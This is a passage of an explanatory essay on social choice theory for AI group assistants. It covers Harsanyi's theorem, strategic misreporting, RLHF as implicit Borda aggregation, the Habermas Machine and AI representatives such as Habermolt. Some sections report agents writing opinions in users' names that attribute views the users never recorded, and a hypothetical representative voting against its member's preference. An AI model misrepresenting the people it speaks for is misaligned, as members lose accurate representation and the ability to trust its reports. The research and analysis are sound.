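John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging result in 1955, from conditions that sound about as modest as Arrow's. He assumed that the group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Yang and colleagues' formula, plus perhaps a constant. A slightly stronger unanimity condition makes all the weights positive.

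Maximin, which judges each result by its worst-off member, doesn't fit these conditions. In one example, plan X is worth 10 to one member and 0 to another, plan Y is worth 0 and 10, and plan Z is worth 4 to each. Tossing a coin between X and Y has an expected value of 5 for each member, so both prefer the toss to Z. But a group using maximin rates both X and Y at 0, so it rates the toss at 0 too and chooses Z.

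The usual objection concerns the second condition, that a group should treat risk as a person does. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin between X and Y is fairer than picking X, since it gives both members a chance. With equal weights, the toss is exactly as good as X under Harsanyi's formula. Anyone who values a fair chance in itself will reject the formula or want to count the fairness as part of each member's utility. The theorem also requires members to agree on the probabilities, and people choosing between solar panels and a bond fund may not.

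Accepting all the conditions still leaves the weights unknown. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* explains that the weights can't be separated from the utilities by observing the group's decisions, because doubling the numbers on one member's utility scale and halving her weight leaves every decision unchanged. Mononen shows that the two can often be distinguished when people depart from expected utility, but that means giving up one of Harsanyi's premises.

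The cooperative's result depends on the weights. If the two fund supporters' points count for 20% more than everyone else's, the fund wins by 58 to 57.2. Rescaling can also change the margins. The four panel supporters gave no plan a score below 4, and if the assistant stretches every member's scores to run from 0 to 10, the lift's lead over the panels shrinks from 16 points to less than 3. Stretching treats the gap between best and worst plan as equal for every member, which is also an assumption about how much people care.

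Sen doubted that Harsanyi's theorem had much to do with utilitarianism, since its utilities only describe how people choose between gambles. In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start from a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless options and assume that it can be extended to gambles in a way that also meets Harsanyi's conditions. They then show that any observer who obeys those conditions must use a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Because the weights can still be unequal, an assistant that adds up people's scores can cite Harsanyi to justify the adding, but it needs another argument for counting everyone equally.

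### Members who misreport

The calculations above were based on honest scores. Suppose instead that one of the two fund supporters lowers her score for the lift from 3 to 0. The lift's total falls to 53, so the fund wins with 54, and she gets the plan she rates at 10 instead of one she rates at 3.

Other members can also misreport their scores. If the four panel supporters give both rivals a zero and everyone else stays honest, the panels win with 40 points against 38 for the fund and 36 for the lift. If all nine members give their favourite a 10 and the rest nothing, the totals are 40, 30 and 20. Adding the scores is then the same as plurality voting, and it loses the information about intensity that was the reason for collecting scores. Under maximin and the Nash product, a single zero works as a veto. Panel supporters like the lift slightly better than the fund, and under maximin one of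 them can make the lift win by giving the fund a zero.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently showed in the 1970s that design can't remove this problem in general. Their theorem covers rules that take members' rankings and always pick exactly one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and members may submit any ranking, then either one member dictates the result, or in some situations a member can get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Scores help with Arrow's theorem but not with this one, because Gibbard's version applies to ballots of any kind.

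Conitzer and colleagues describe a case in which a well-chosen rule does help. Three people rate a chatbot's answer. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system averages the ratings, she can report 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to her own view. If it takes the median, the result stays at 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. Under the median rule, someone who only wants to bring the result closer to her true rating never gains by misreporting.

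The cooperative's members, by contrast, care about which plan wins. Their median scores are 0 for the panels, 5 for the lift and 6 for the fund, so the fund would win. But if one lift supporter cuts her score for the fund from 6 to 0, the fund's median falls to 4 and the lift wins. A rule that resists manipulation when people rate one thing may therefore not resist it when they choose among several.

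The cooperative has a better option because its plans fit on a line. The assistant can ask each member only for her favourite, order the answers along the line and pick the middle one. The fifth of the nine answers is the lift. A fund supporter who pretends to prefer something else can only leave the result unchanged or move it further from the fund, and the same is true of panel supporters at the other end, so nobody gains by lying. But this holds only while preferences fit the line, and the result doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels.

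The theorem doesn't show that misreporting will be common. The fund supporter could tip the sum only because she knew, or guessed, that the lift was ahead by less than three points. Conitzer and colleagues note that incentives to manipulate may weaken when voters don't know each other's preferences, but that designers often can't guarantee this ignorance. Still, an assistant that collects scores privately and shows no running totals makes it harder for members to work out how to change the result by misreporting, unless it works this out for them by answering a question about what it would take for the fund to win.

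### The hidden vote in training

A group assistant also brings the results of an earlier aggregation with it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number that fits their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers with high numbers. The usual method assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

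e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b)))

where r is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it treats all the comparisons as the slightly erratic choices of one person.

The comparisons used to train a reward model usually come from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that rewards learned from such pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of evenly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Developers who pool feedback this way have adopted a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

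Suppose a developer trained a reward model on the pairwise choices of the cooperative's nine members. The panels win four-ninths of their comparisons with each rival. The lift wins five-ninths against the panels and seven-ninths against the fund, and the fund wins five-ninths against the panels and two-ninths against the lift. The totals are 8 ninths for the panels, 12 for the lift and 7 for the fund, matching the Borda row of the table. The reward model would rank the lift first, the panels second and the fund last, although most members prefer the fund to the panels and the fund's total score is 14 points higher than the panels'.

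Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme that helps low-income students pay for college. Training on the pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. This is the intensity problem again, since a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

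The paper proves that the order learned from pooled preferences generally matches the order of average utility if people's disagreements are spread in the same way around every answer. But no method that uses only the comparisons can recover that order in every case, even with unlimited data. And because Borda count is open to manipulation, people who give feedback can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

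The paper's remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single number, so that disagreement is visible. It was tested on a public dataset in which some raters judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In cases designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of the estimated range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68% to 66%. The models are old, and the disagreement came more from the raters' different instructions than from differences between the raters themselves. The idea should still carry over to a group assistant, which could report whether a plan averages 6 because everyone gave it a 6 or because half the members love it and the rest hate it.

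It also matters whose comparisons are pooled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that if developers pool labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model optimises an implicit aggregation rule, and it is a mistake to call the result society's preferences. A cooperative's members almost certainly weren't among the contractors. If the trained model tends towards some kinds of advice, that tendency can affect the recommendation even when the assistant adds up the members' own scores correctly.

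### How much welfare comparisons lose

A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), measures this loss with a ratio: the best average utility that any policy could reach, divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users, and a value of 1 means that nothing is lost. If the cooperative's scores measure utility on a common scale, choosing the panels by plurality gives a ratio of 56/40, or 1.4, for that one population.

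In their model each user has her own utilities, between 0 and 1, and prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

Here β measures how reliably she picks the answer she likes better, as it did for the members sharing a boiler. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many users there are. This is about 1.08 when β is 1, and about 2.5 when β is 5. The more reliably people choose, the less their choices show about how much they care.

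The proof considers a small minority with a strong preference and a large majority with a weak one. Let β be 5, and suppose that 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When users compare the special answer with any other, it wins almost exactly half the time, because the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority only leans the other way. Any two of the other answers also each win half the time against each other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the rest have 0.08, but the data look the same whichever answer is the special one. With enough answers to choose from, a method that uses only these comparisons can hardly do better than guessing.

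Some methods lose more than this unavoidable amount. When β is large, RLHF's guarantee is at least about twice as bad, even with no other limits on training. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, one of them very popular. People compare the popular answer with the other two far more often than they compare those two with each other, so the rewards for the less popular answers depend mostly on how each fares against the popular one. If the original model almost never produces the popular answer, the trained model is left with the other two, and the badly fitted rewards can steer it to the one that is far worse on average.

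An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower bound exactly, with or without the limit on how far the model may move. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery would beat in head-to-head comparisons. If one option beats all the others, as the lift does, and choosing it every time is permitted, the lottery always picks it. Nash learning is therefore related to the Condorcet comparison, while RLHF is related to Borda count.

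All these guarantees concern the average user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, ask for the same guarantee within every group on a list, including overlapping groups such as parents and people who work from home. Their method learns from one comparison per user and may give different groups different answers. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating comparisons from the ratings and measuring distortion on ratings they had held back.

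| Method | Average distortion in the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Group-by-group learning | 1.08 |
| Untrained lottery, each coffee equally likely | 1.12 |
| The same learning method, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 |

Training on everyone's feedback raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-off group would have done better with no training. The researchers call the study exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, so the exact figures deserve some caution, though the group-by-group method also did better in a second test, which used ratings written by a language model.

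Most of this gain isn't available to the cooperative, because its nine households will get one lift or none. Coffee drinkers can each have a different coffee, and a chatbot can give different users different answers. Brodkey and colleagues' simplest example has two equally common types of user who each like only one of two answers. Any single lottery yields an average of 0.5, while giving each type its favourite yields 1. A group that has to share one outcome therefore gets only 0.5. The cooperative's assistant can do better in another way, by asking nine people how much they care, which developers can't easily do with millions of anonymous comparisons.

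### Do the theorems rule out alignment with a group?

Drawing on results like Arrow's, Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that, under fairly broad assumptions, no unique voting protocol can align AI systems with everyone through RLHF and a democratic process. Mishra adds that aligning a system with the values of all individuals will always violate some individual's private ethical preferences, so universal alignment by this route is impossible.

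The first claim is right if alignment means satisfying all of Arrow's conditions using only rankings. But no parliament or housing cooperative satisfies them either, and people don't usually conclude that collective decisions are impossible. Conitzer and colleagues draw a different lesson from the theorem than Mishra does. They conclude that a group that wants to avoid dictators and vetoes has to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that many reasonable rules become available once it does. The loss is real, as the example of the panels' three suppliers showed, but it is limited, and a group can guard against it by agreeing on the options before anyone votes.

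It seems true and important that no protocol is uniquely right. The cooperative's six rules produced three different winners, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one of them. So someone has to choose the rule and answer for the choice. This is close to Mishra's policy advice that model builders should have to disclose their voting rules.

The claim about private preferences resembles another result of Sen's, often called the liberal paradox. Suppose two neighbours have one tin of red paint, enough for one front door. Ann hates red but would rather have it on her own door than see Bea enjoy it. Bea loves red and would like it on her own door, but would like it even more on Ann's. Each has the right to decide about her own door, so Ann's right ranks painting neither door above painting Ann's, and Bea's right ranks painting Bea's above painting neither. Yet both prefer painting Ann's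 door to painting Bea's, so the rankings form a cycle. Respecting private rights can therefore conflict with respecting unanimous wishes when people have strong views about each other's business. This is a reason for a group assistant not to put private matters to a vote. It is a weaker objection to voting on how to spend common money, because that isn't a private matter.

Mishra also advises developers to align systems narrowly with particular groups of users. Even the members of a nine-person cooperative disagree, though, and Arrow's theorem applies to any group of at least two people choosing among at least three options. Narrowing the group helps when its remaining members agree. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method's distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer, provided that training can select that answer. Splitting users into smaller groups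 that are just as divided helps much less.

The theorems also fit trained models poorly in practice. Arrow's voters rank a short list of options, but a model's options are, strictly speaking, all the possible settings of its parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason classical results have been hard to apply. Nobody can rank those settings, so an impossibility proof about ranking them has little direct bearing on what people experience. A group assistant that recommends one of three plans is much closer to Arrow's setting.

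Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a way to test such a system without requiring perfection. They treat the whole system as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, P_N) = Y

X is the request, P₁ is what the first person says she wants, and so on up to the Nth person, and Y is what the system produces. When the request is held fixed, the system is a social choice function, which turns people's preferences into one outcome. A language model that gives different answers on different days will never satisfy a condition like Arrow's every time, but a tester can count how often it fails. According to the paper, even established voting rules meet some basic conditions only most of the time.

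One such condition is participation, which requires that nobody end up worse off for having stated her preferences. To test it on the cooperative, someone would run the assistant once with all nine members' views and then nine more times, leaving out a different member each time, and check whether any member would have preferred the recommendation made without her. Each version would need several runs to separate a real effect from chance. Another test compares the recommendation based on all nine members' views with the one the assistant gives when it knows nothing of their wishes. Consulting the members did harm if most of them prefer the recommendation made without that information.

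Failure rates depend on the test cases. A system that fails one time in a hundred on ordinary requests may fail much more often when a member looks for requests that make it fail. A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. For example, anonymity requires that swapping two members' ballots makes no difference, so an assistant that ignores all ballots passes. Bachmann and colleagues present no experiments, so nobody yet knows how today's models would score. They also leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each one gets. The cooperative's statutes may settle both questions by giving each member one vote, but they probably don't mention the tenant who sublets a room on the fourth floor and would use the lift every day.

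## AI systems that draft shared statements or speak for members

A language model can write new options for a group to consider, whereas a voting rule can only choose among existing ones. The model might read what nine households think about the 90,000 euros and propose a smaller lift that serves only the upper floors, with the rest of the money going into the bond fund. It could also argue and vote on behalf of a member who is in hospital on the day of the meeting.

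An AI mediator drafts a shared statement from the views of members who take part themselves, while an AI representative speaks or votes for an absent member. Members can correct a mediator's mistakes because they read its draft and can reject it before it takes effect. An absent member may never learn what her representative said, so good results for mediators don't automatically carry over to representatives.

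### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system of two language models and a voting rule. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

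1. Up to five participants each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The second model predicts how each participant would rank the 16, judging by what she wrote.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners to show.
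5. Participants rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement.
7. The machine drafts again with the critiques in hand. Participants rank the new statements and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants never read each other's words. Professional mediators sometimes work this way too, meeting each side privately before they propose anything.

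The Schulze method compares candidates in pairs, as the Condorcet comparison does, but also handles cycles. Suppose the cooperative's nine members rank three drafts. Draft A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method rates each chain of victories by its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, so it wins.

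The Schulze method suits machine-written candidates because near-copies of a statement don't split its support. Under Borda count, listing the panels three times was enough for them to beat the lift. The lift would still win under the Schulze method, however many times the assistant listed the panels.

The predicted rankings are the riskier part. DeepMind trained the second model on earlier participants' rankings, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use in RLHF. But this model predicts each person's ranking separately, from her own opinion, so the vote still reflects disagreements that a pooled score would hide. Participants see only the drafts that win the simulated votes, so if the model misreads a member's opinion, the draft she would have liked best may lose before anyone has read it.

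### What the 2023 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues collected their data between January and August 2023 from 5,734 UK adults, most of them recruited through an online platform. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which was already old when *Science* published the results in October 2024. Newer models may write better drafts, but when the researchers only prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model, it did worse than the smaller ones they had trained for the task.

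To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Neither the human mediators nor the machine had a critique phase in this comparison. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. This is a real but modest lead over amateurs, and a cooperative can infer little from it about how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator or with a managing agent who has known the building for ten years.

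Much of the value seems to come from the critiques. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it just because it came later and they had worked on it. To check this, the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from a machine given the critiques alongside statements from one that wasn't. The groups preferred the statements that used their critiques.

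Critiques also changed how much weight the statements gave to minority views. The researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, and measured where each text fell on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then treated the group statement as a weighted average:

position of statement = w × (minority's position) + (1 − w) × (majority's position)

On average, the minority (members on the less popular side of the question) made up 29% of a group. The weight on the minority's opinions, w, was 0.29 for the first statements and 0.36 for the revised ones. On a scale where the minority's opinions averaged 0 and the majority's averaged 10, the first statement would fall at 7.1 and the revised one at 6.4. It looks as though the first draft weighted the majority's opinions in proportion to its size, the minority objected, and the second draft moved somewhat closer to the minority's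 view.

That is encouraging for a lift supporter among neighbours who want something else, but the measure is crude. The positions of people's written opinions correlated only moderately with their own ratings (0.64). A statement's position also shows how far it leans, but not whether it mentions the stairs. Outside judges found no significant difference between machine and human statements in how well they included the minority's view.

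Participants' own opinions also moved closer together. Group agreement, measured as the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed, rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share with every member on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A control group whose members read each other's opinions without a mediator showed no such change. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the cause may be mediation itself rather than anything special to the machine.

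Majorities grew more often than minorities, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further when more of the statements they saw leaned towards the majority, which counts against the simplest explanation, that repetition wore people down. They repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. In this sample, support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

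*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team, is more cautious and identifies three places where unfairness can enter. First, the 2023 system avoided exact duplicates among its candidate statements but did not ensure that they covered the range of opinions. Second, the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. The team suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted votes. Third, someone must choose the counting rule. A 2022 predecessor, which used a language model trained to write consensus statements, was tested with various ways of combining predicted scores, from a plain sum to a rule that considered only the most dissenting person. The later system uses rankings instead, which avoids comparing one person's scores with another's.

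The 2026 assessment also leaves open whether the method works in large groups. The experiments used groups of at most five people, and drafts meant to satisfy a thousand people may be bland. It would also be hard to tell whether a sentence rested on an opinion the model had invented. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand residents into a hundred groups of ten, finding common ground in each group and then merging the results in stages, so that people can inspect every stage. A group of nine households could instead read one another's opinions in an evening.

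Incentives are the bigger concern for a small cooperative. The 2023 participants had nothing to gain by misleading the machine, and Tessler and colleagues say it isn't known whether people would act in good faith when the stakes are real. One fund supporter could swing the sum of scores by lowering a single number. In a written opinion she can be subtler, for example by greatly exaggerating her opposition to the lift in the hope that the draft will move towards her view.

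### Whether a mediator should aim at agreement

Some critics object to the goal of consensus rather than to the results. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe raises concerns about the nature of the agreement that a consensus generator produces, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality built into the generator. Zaghouani (2026) sets out the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the discourse that should guide deliberation rather than as the purpose of deliberating, presumably because people must already accept some shared terms before they can argue productively. A machine that searches for the most acceptable text turns this precondition into a target. Participants then lose some of their communicative autonomy, meaning their ability to work out a position by exchanging reasons with others.

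Suppose the machine finds that all nine members of the cooperative endorse "We want to spend the money responsibly, keep the building comfortable and think of future residents." Nobody has learned why the member on the fourth floor needs the lift or why two households are afraid of losing their savings. The statement may even do harm, because anyone who reopens the argument now seems to be going back on an agreement.

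Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the machine gives humans a secondary role. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experiment's statistics but still argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. These objections apply even if the machine writes well, and better drafts might make the problem worse by giving people less reason to talk to each other.

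The best reply is that people can have "common ground" without agreeing on the answer. Tessler and colleagues use the term for whatever participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A good statement can therefore set out where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. People may also endorse a statement because the process was fair, even if they disagree with part of it. The draft is also only a proposal, which they can criticise, change or refuse.

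The reply shows that a mediator could respect disagreement, but not that this one will, because it selects drafts by their predicted rankings. It would choose an honest list of disagreements only if people were likely to rank one highly. Volpe's worry also has some force, since participants who never spoke to one another converged in their opinions after reading machine-written text. Most of them didn't seem to mind. In about two-thirds of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure. Whether this is successful deliberation or a substitute for it depends on why a group deliberates. A cooperative whose members will live in the same building for twenty years probably needs them to understand each other as well as to approve a text.

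Changing the goal might address much of the objection. Zaghouani proposes that every draft include at least one minority critique and a line naming the remaining conflicts of values. The score for choosing a draft would reward endorsement, coverage of the main views and attention to minorities, and subtract points for leaving out important critiques. Software would link each clause to the opinions behind it and test the link by deleting an opinion and checking whether the clause changed. Members could then challenge a clause that misrepresented them. The design has no experimental results yet, and someone would still have to set the score's weights. But a group could already use the simplest part by telling its assistant to end each draft with the points on which members still disagree.

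### What it means to represent someone

If a member can't take part at all, someone has to decide what counts as speaking for her faithfully. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring a "digital clone", which would say whatever she would say in every situation, is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because a representative needn't share her favourite expressions or her spelling, and too lax because a test that compares one message at a time can miss small errors that build up over a discussion.

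They propose judging a representative by the result instead. In their definition of digital representation, the representative's participation should lead to a collective outcome equivalent to the one that the person's own participation would have led to. They measure the shortfall as

max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

Here ω is the outcome when the person takes part herself, and ω′ is the outcome when the representative replaces her. Q turns an outcome into a payoff for each participant, E is the average over chance, and L is the size of the difference. The decision mechanism, τ, could be a vote or a mediator. Taking the maximum means judging the representative by the worst case among the mechanisms and payoffs considered. A perfect representative has a shortfall of zero.

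Whether a representative's error changes the outcome can depend on the voting rule. Suppose one of the three lift supporters scored the plans 0, 10 and 6, but her representative reports 0, 7 and 6. The result stays the same under plurality and Borda count, because her ranking is unchanged. But if the cooperative adds up the scores, the lift's total drops from 56 to 53 and the fund wins with 54. Nobody can therefore certify a representative without knowing which rule the group will use.

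Judging a representative by outcomes can also miss a bad vote. The panels win under plurality with four votes to three and two. Suppose a fund supporter's representative votes for the panels, which she scored at zero. The panels would have won anyway, so the representative passes under that rule and with those other votes. Few people would call this faithful. Testing under many mechanisms and many combinations of other votes would expose the fault, but a real group that sees only its own result wouldn't notice it. So it seems sensible to require both that the outcome be right and that the member, shown what her representative did, would accept it as hers.

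Under this definition, a perfect representative also repeats the mistakes she would have made. If she wrongly believes that panels make roofs leak, it votes on that belief rather than correcting it. That is probably the right default, because the alternative is to let software guess what she would want if she were better informed.

In work first presented in 2023, Jarrett and colleagues trained language models on opinions and critiques from an earlier UK consensus study, in which a mediator worked with three to five people at a time. They conclude that it is feasible to train a model to represent an individual. The work covers only one setting, where a competent mediator may reduce the effect of a representative's errors.

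Predicting choices is a narrower task, and some evidence suggests models can do it. In Gudiño-Rosero's thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), volunteers chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the two main candidates' programmes. Models trained on some of the choices predicted the rest more accurately than the assumption that volunteers always sided with the candidate closest to their declared politics. That assumption is easy to beat, since many left-wing voters like a few right-wing policies. The result still suggests that, with enough examples of someone's choices, a model can learn more about her than which party she supports, but a cooperative would rarely have dozens of past choices per member.

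### Habermolt: representatives in public use

Because AI representatives are a new idea, the most informative evidence may come from a system that people have used. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI representatives deliberate for their users. By late May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

A user's agent first interviews her and keeps notes on her views. It then runs at intervals she sets, looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her. In each one, it writes an opinion in her name, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method to choose a winner. Anyone can join at any time, and when a new statement appears, the system places it in the middle of every existing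 ranking until the agents next check the deliberation. The agent can take part without the user's knowledge, although she can change or withdraw anything it has written. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews her on that topic before taking part.

The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the opinions that agents wrote alone with those that followed a topic interview. This measure compares texts as lists of numbers and approaches 1 as the texts become more alike.

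| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity within a deliberation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| From memory, by agents hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without their users' input began with the same four words, though nearly all those agents had substantial notes to work from. Agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were no more varied. The most likely explanation is that when a model's notes don't cover a topic, it writes what models generally write about that topic. For example, an agent would then attribute a reasonable-sounding view on bond funds to a member who had no recorded view on them.

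The comparison rests on only 33 interview opinions, and users who sit through an interview may already hold stronger views. Variety is also an imperfect sign of accuracy, because people do sometimes agree. Agents with longer profiles wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15. This suggests that a cooperative's AI representative may learn more about a member's views from a ten-minute conversation with her about the lift than from three years of her emails.

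Low and colleagues also tested the final statements. For ten deliberations, they compared the site's own method with nine others. Two language models judged whether each agent would prefer a statement to a baseline that a single model had written after reading all the opinions. The two judging models also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

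| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Actionability (same judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own voting | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

The researchers conclude that the more representative statements were less actionable. This makes sense, because a text that names a contractor and a deadline gives people something to object to, while a text that stays close to what everyone shares tends to be vague. The size of the trade-off is very uncertain. Specific statements lost badly to the baseline in GPT-5.4 mini's ratings, but in Claude Haiku 4.5's they beat it almost as often as the site's own statements did. The researchers did not ask the users themselves. The cooperative could reasonably let the vote produce a general statement first, then have a person or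 an AI system turn it into two or three definite plans for a second vote by members.

Users' ability to correct their agents is supposed to be the main safeguard, but only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. Some may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked, despite a weekly email showing them the action that a language model rated most likely to misrepresent them. When users did make a correction, the agent usually updated its notes, but its earlier opinions in similar deliberations did not change. The site also had no way to distinguish corrections of errors from changes of mind. Being able to make corrections protects members only if they check what their agents have said, and people appoint representatives largely because they don't have time to do that.

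### Representatives that argue over a budget

Habermolt's agents write and rank statements. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studies "pluralistic agents", representatives that argue with each other, and tests whether each gets a fair share of influence. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then joins a discussion in which every agent sends one message per round. A separate model writes a policy and revises it as the discussion proceeds.

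The first trial used 1,000 discussions on how to govern swarms of AI agents, with language models also playing the people. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get some disagreement, the researchers switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more for one means less for another. So groups that let representatives discuss general principles may see agreement that disappears when the discussion turns to money.

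In the budget task, influence means how close the final budget comes to what the represented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80. The researchers ran 5,947 of these discussions and varied the agents' instructions at random. People got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferred numbers. Asking for exaggerated numbers also helped, but less than stating the true ones. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and agents running on Mistral Large had less influence than those on the other models tested. Telling an agent to argue more analytically, or less so, made no significant difference.

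None of these advantages depends on how much a person needs the money or how good her reasons are. If the cooperative's members each brought their own assistant, a member with a better subscription and blunter instructions could pull the budget her way. Neighbours who noticed would tell their own agents to be stubborn too. Some remedies are easy, such as setting a standard message length, rotating the speaking order and using one model for everybody, though a single model brings back the problem of sameness. The result about exaggeration is the encouraging exception, because it gives people a reason to have their agents quote honest figures.

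The researchers then tried a simplified version with 746 people in the United States. Each took part in three processes in random order. In one they joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, and in the third a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the three at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 on average. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The first of these figures depends on which measure of satisfaction one uses:

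| Measure | Gain from a representative | Gain from taking part directly | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Gains are measured in standard deviations relative to the single system. The headline proportion matches the most favourable of the three satisfaction measures. All three rank representatives between the two alternatives, so that ranking looks reliable even if the proportion doesn't.

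In this study, people who took part directly talked with four AI agents playing invented people. Some found it hard to keep up. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, they split evenly between wanting to join it themselves and wanting an agent to represent them. The study measured how people felt about the process, which matters for whether they accept the result, but it can't show whether the final budgets served them well. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were at least moderately worried that others could manipulate such a system.

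### Groups of models that agree too easily

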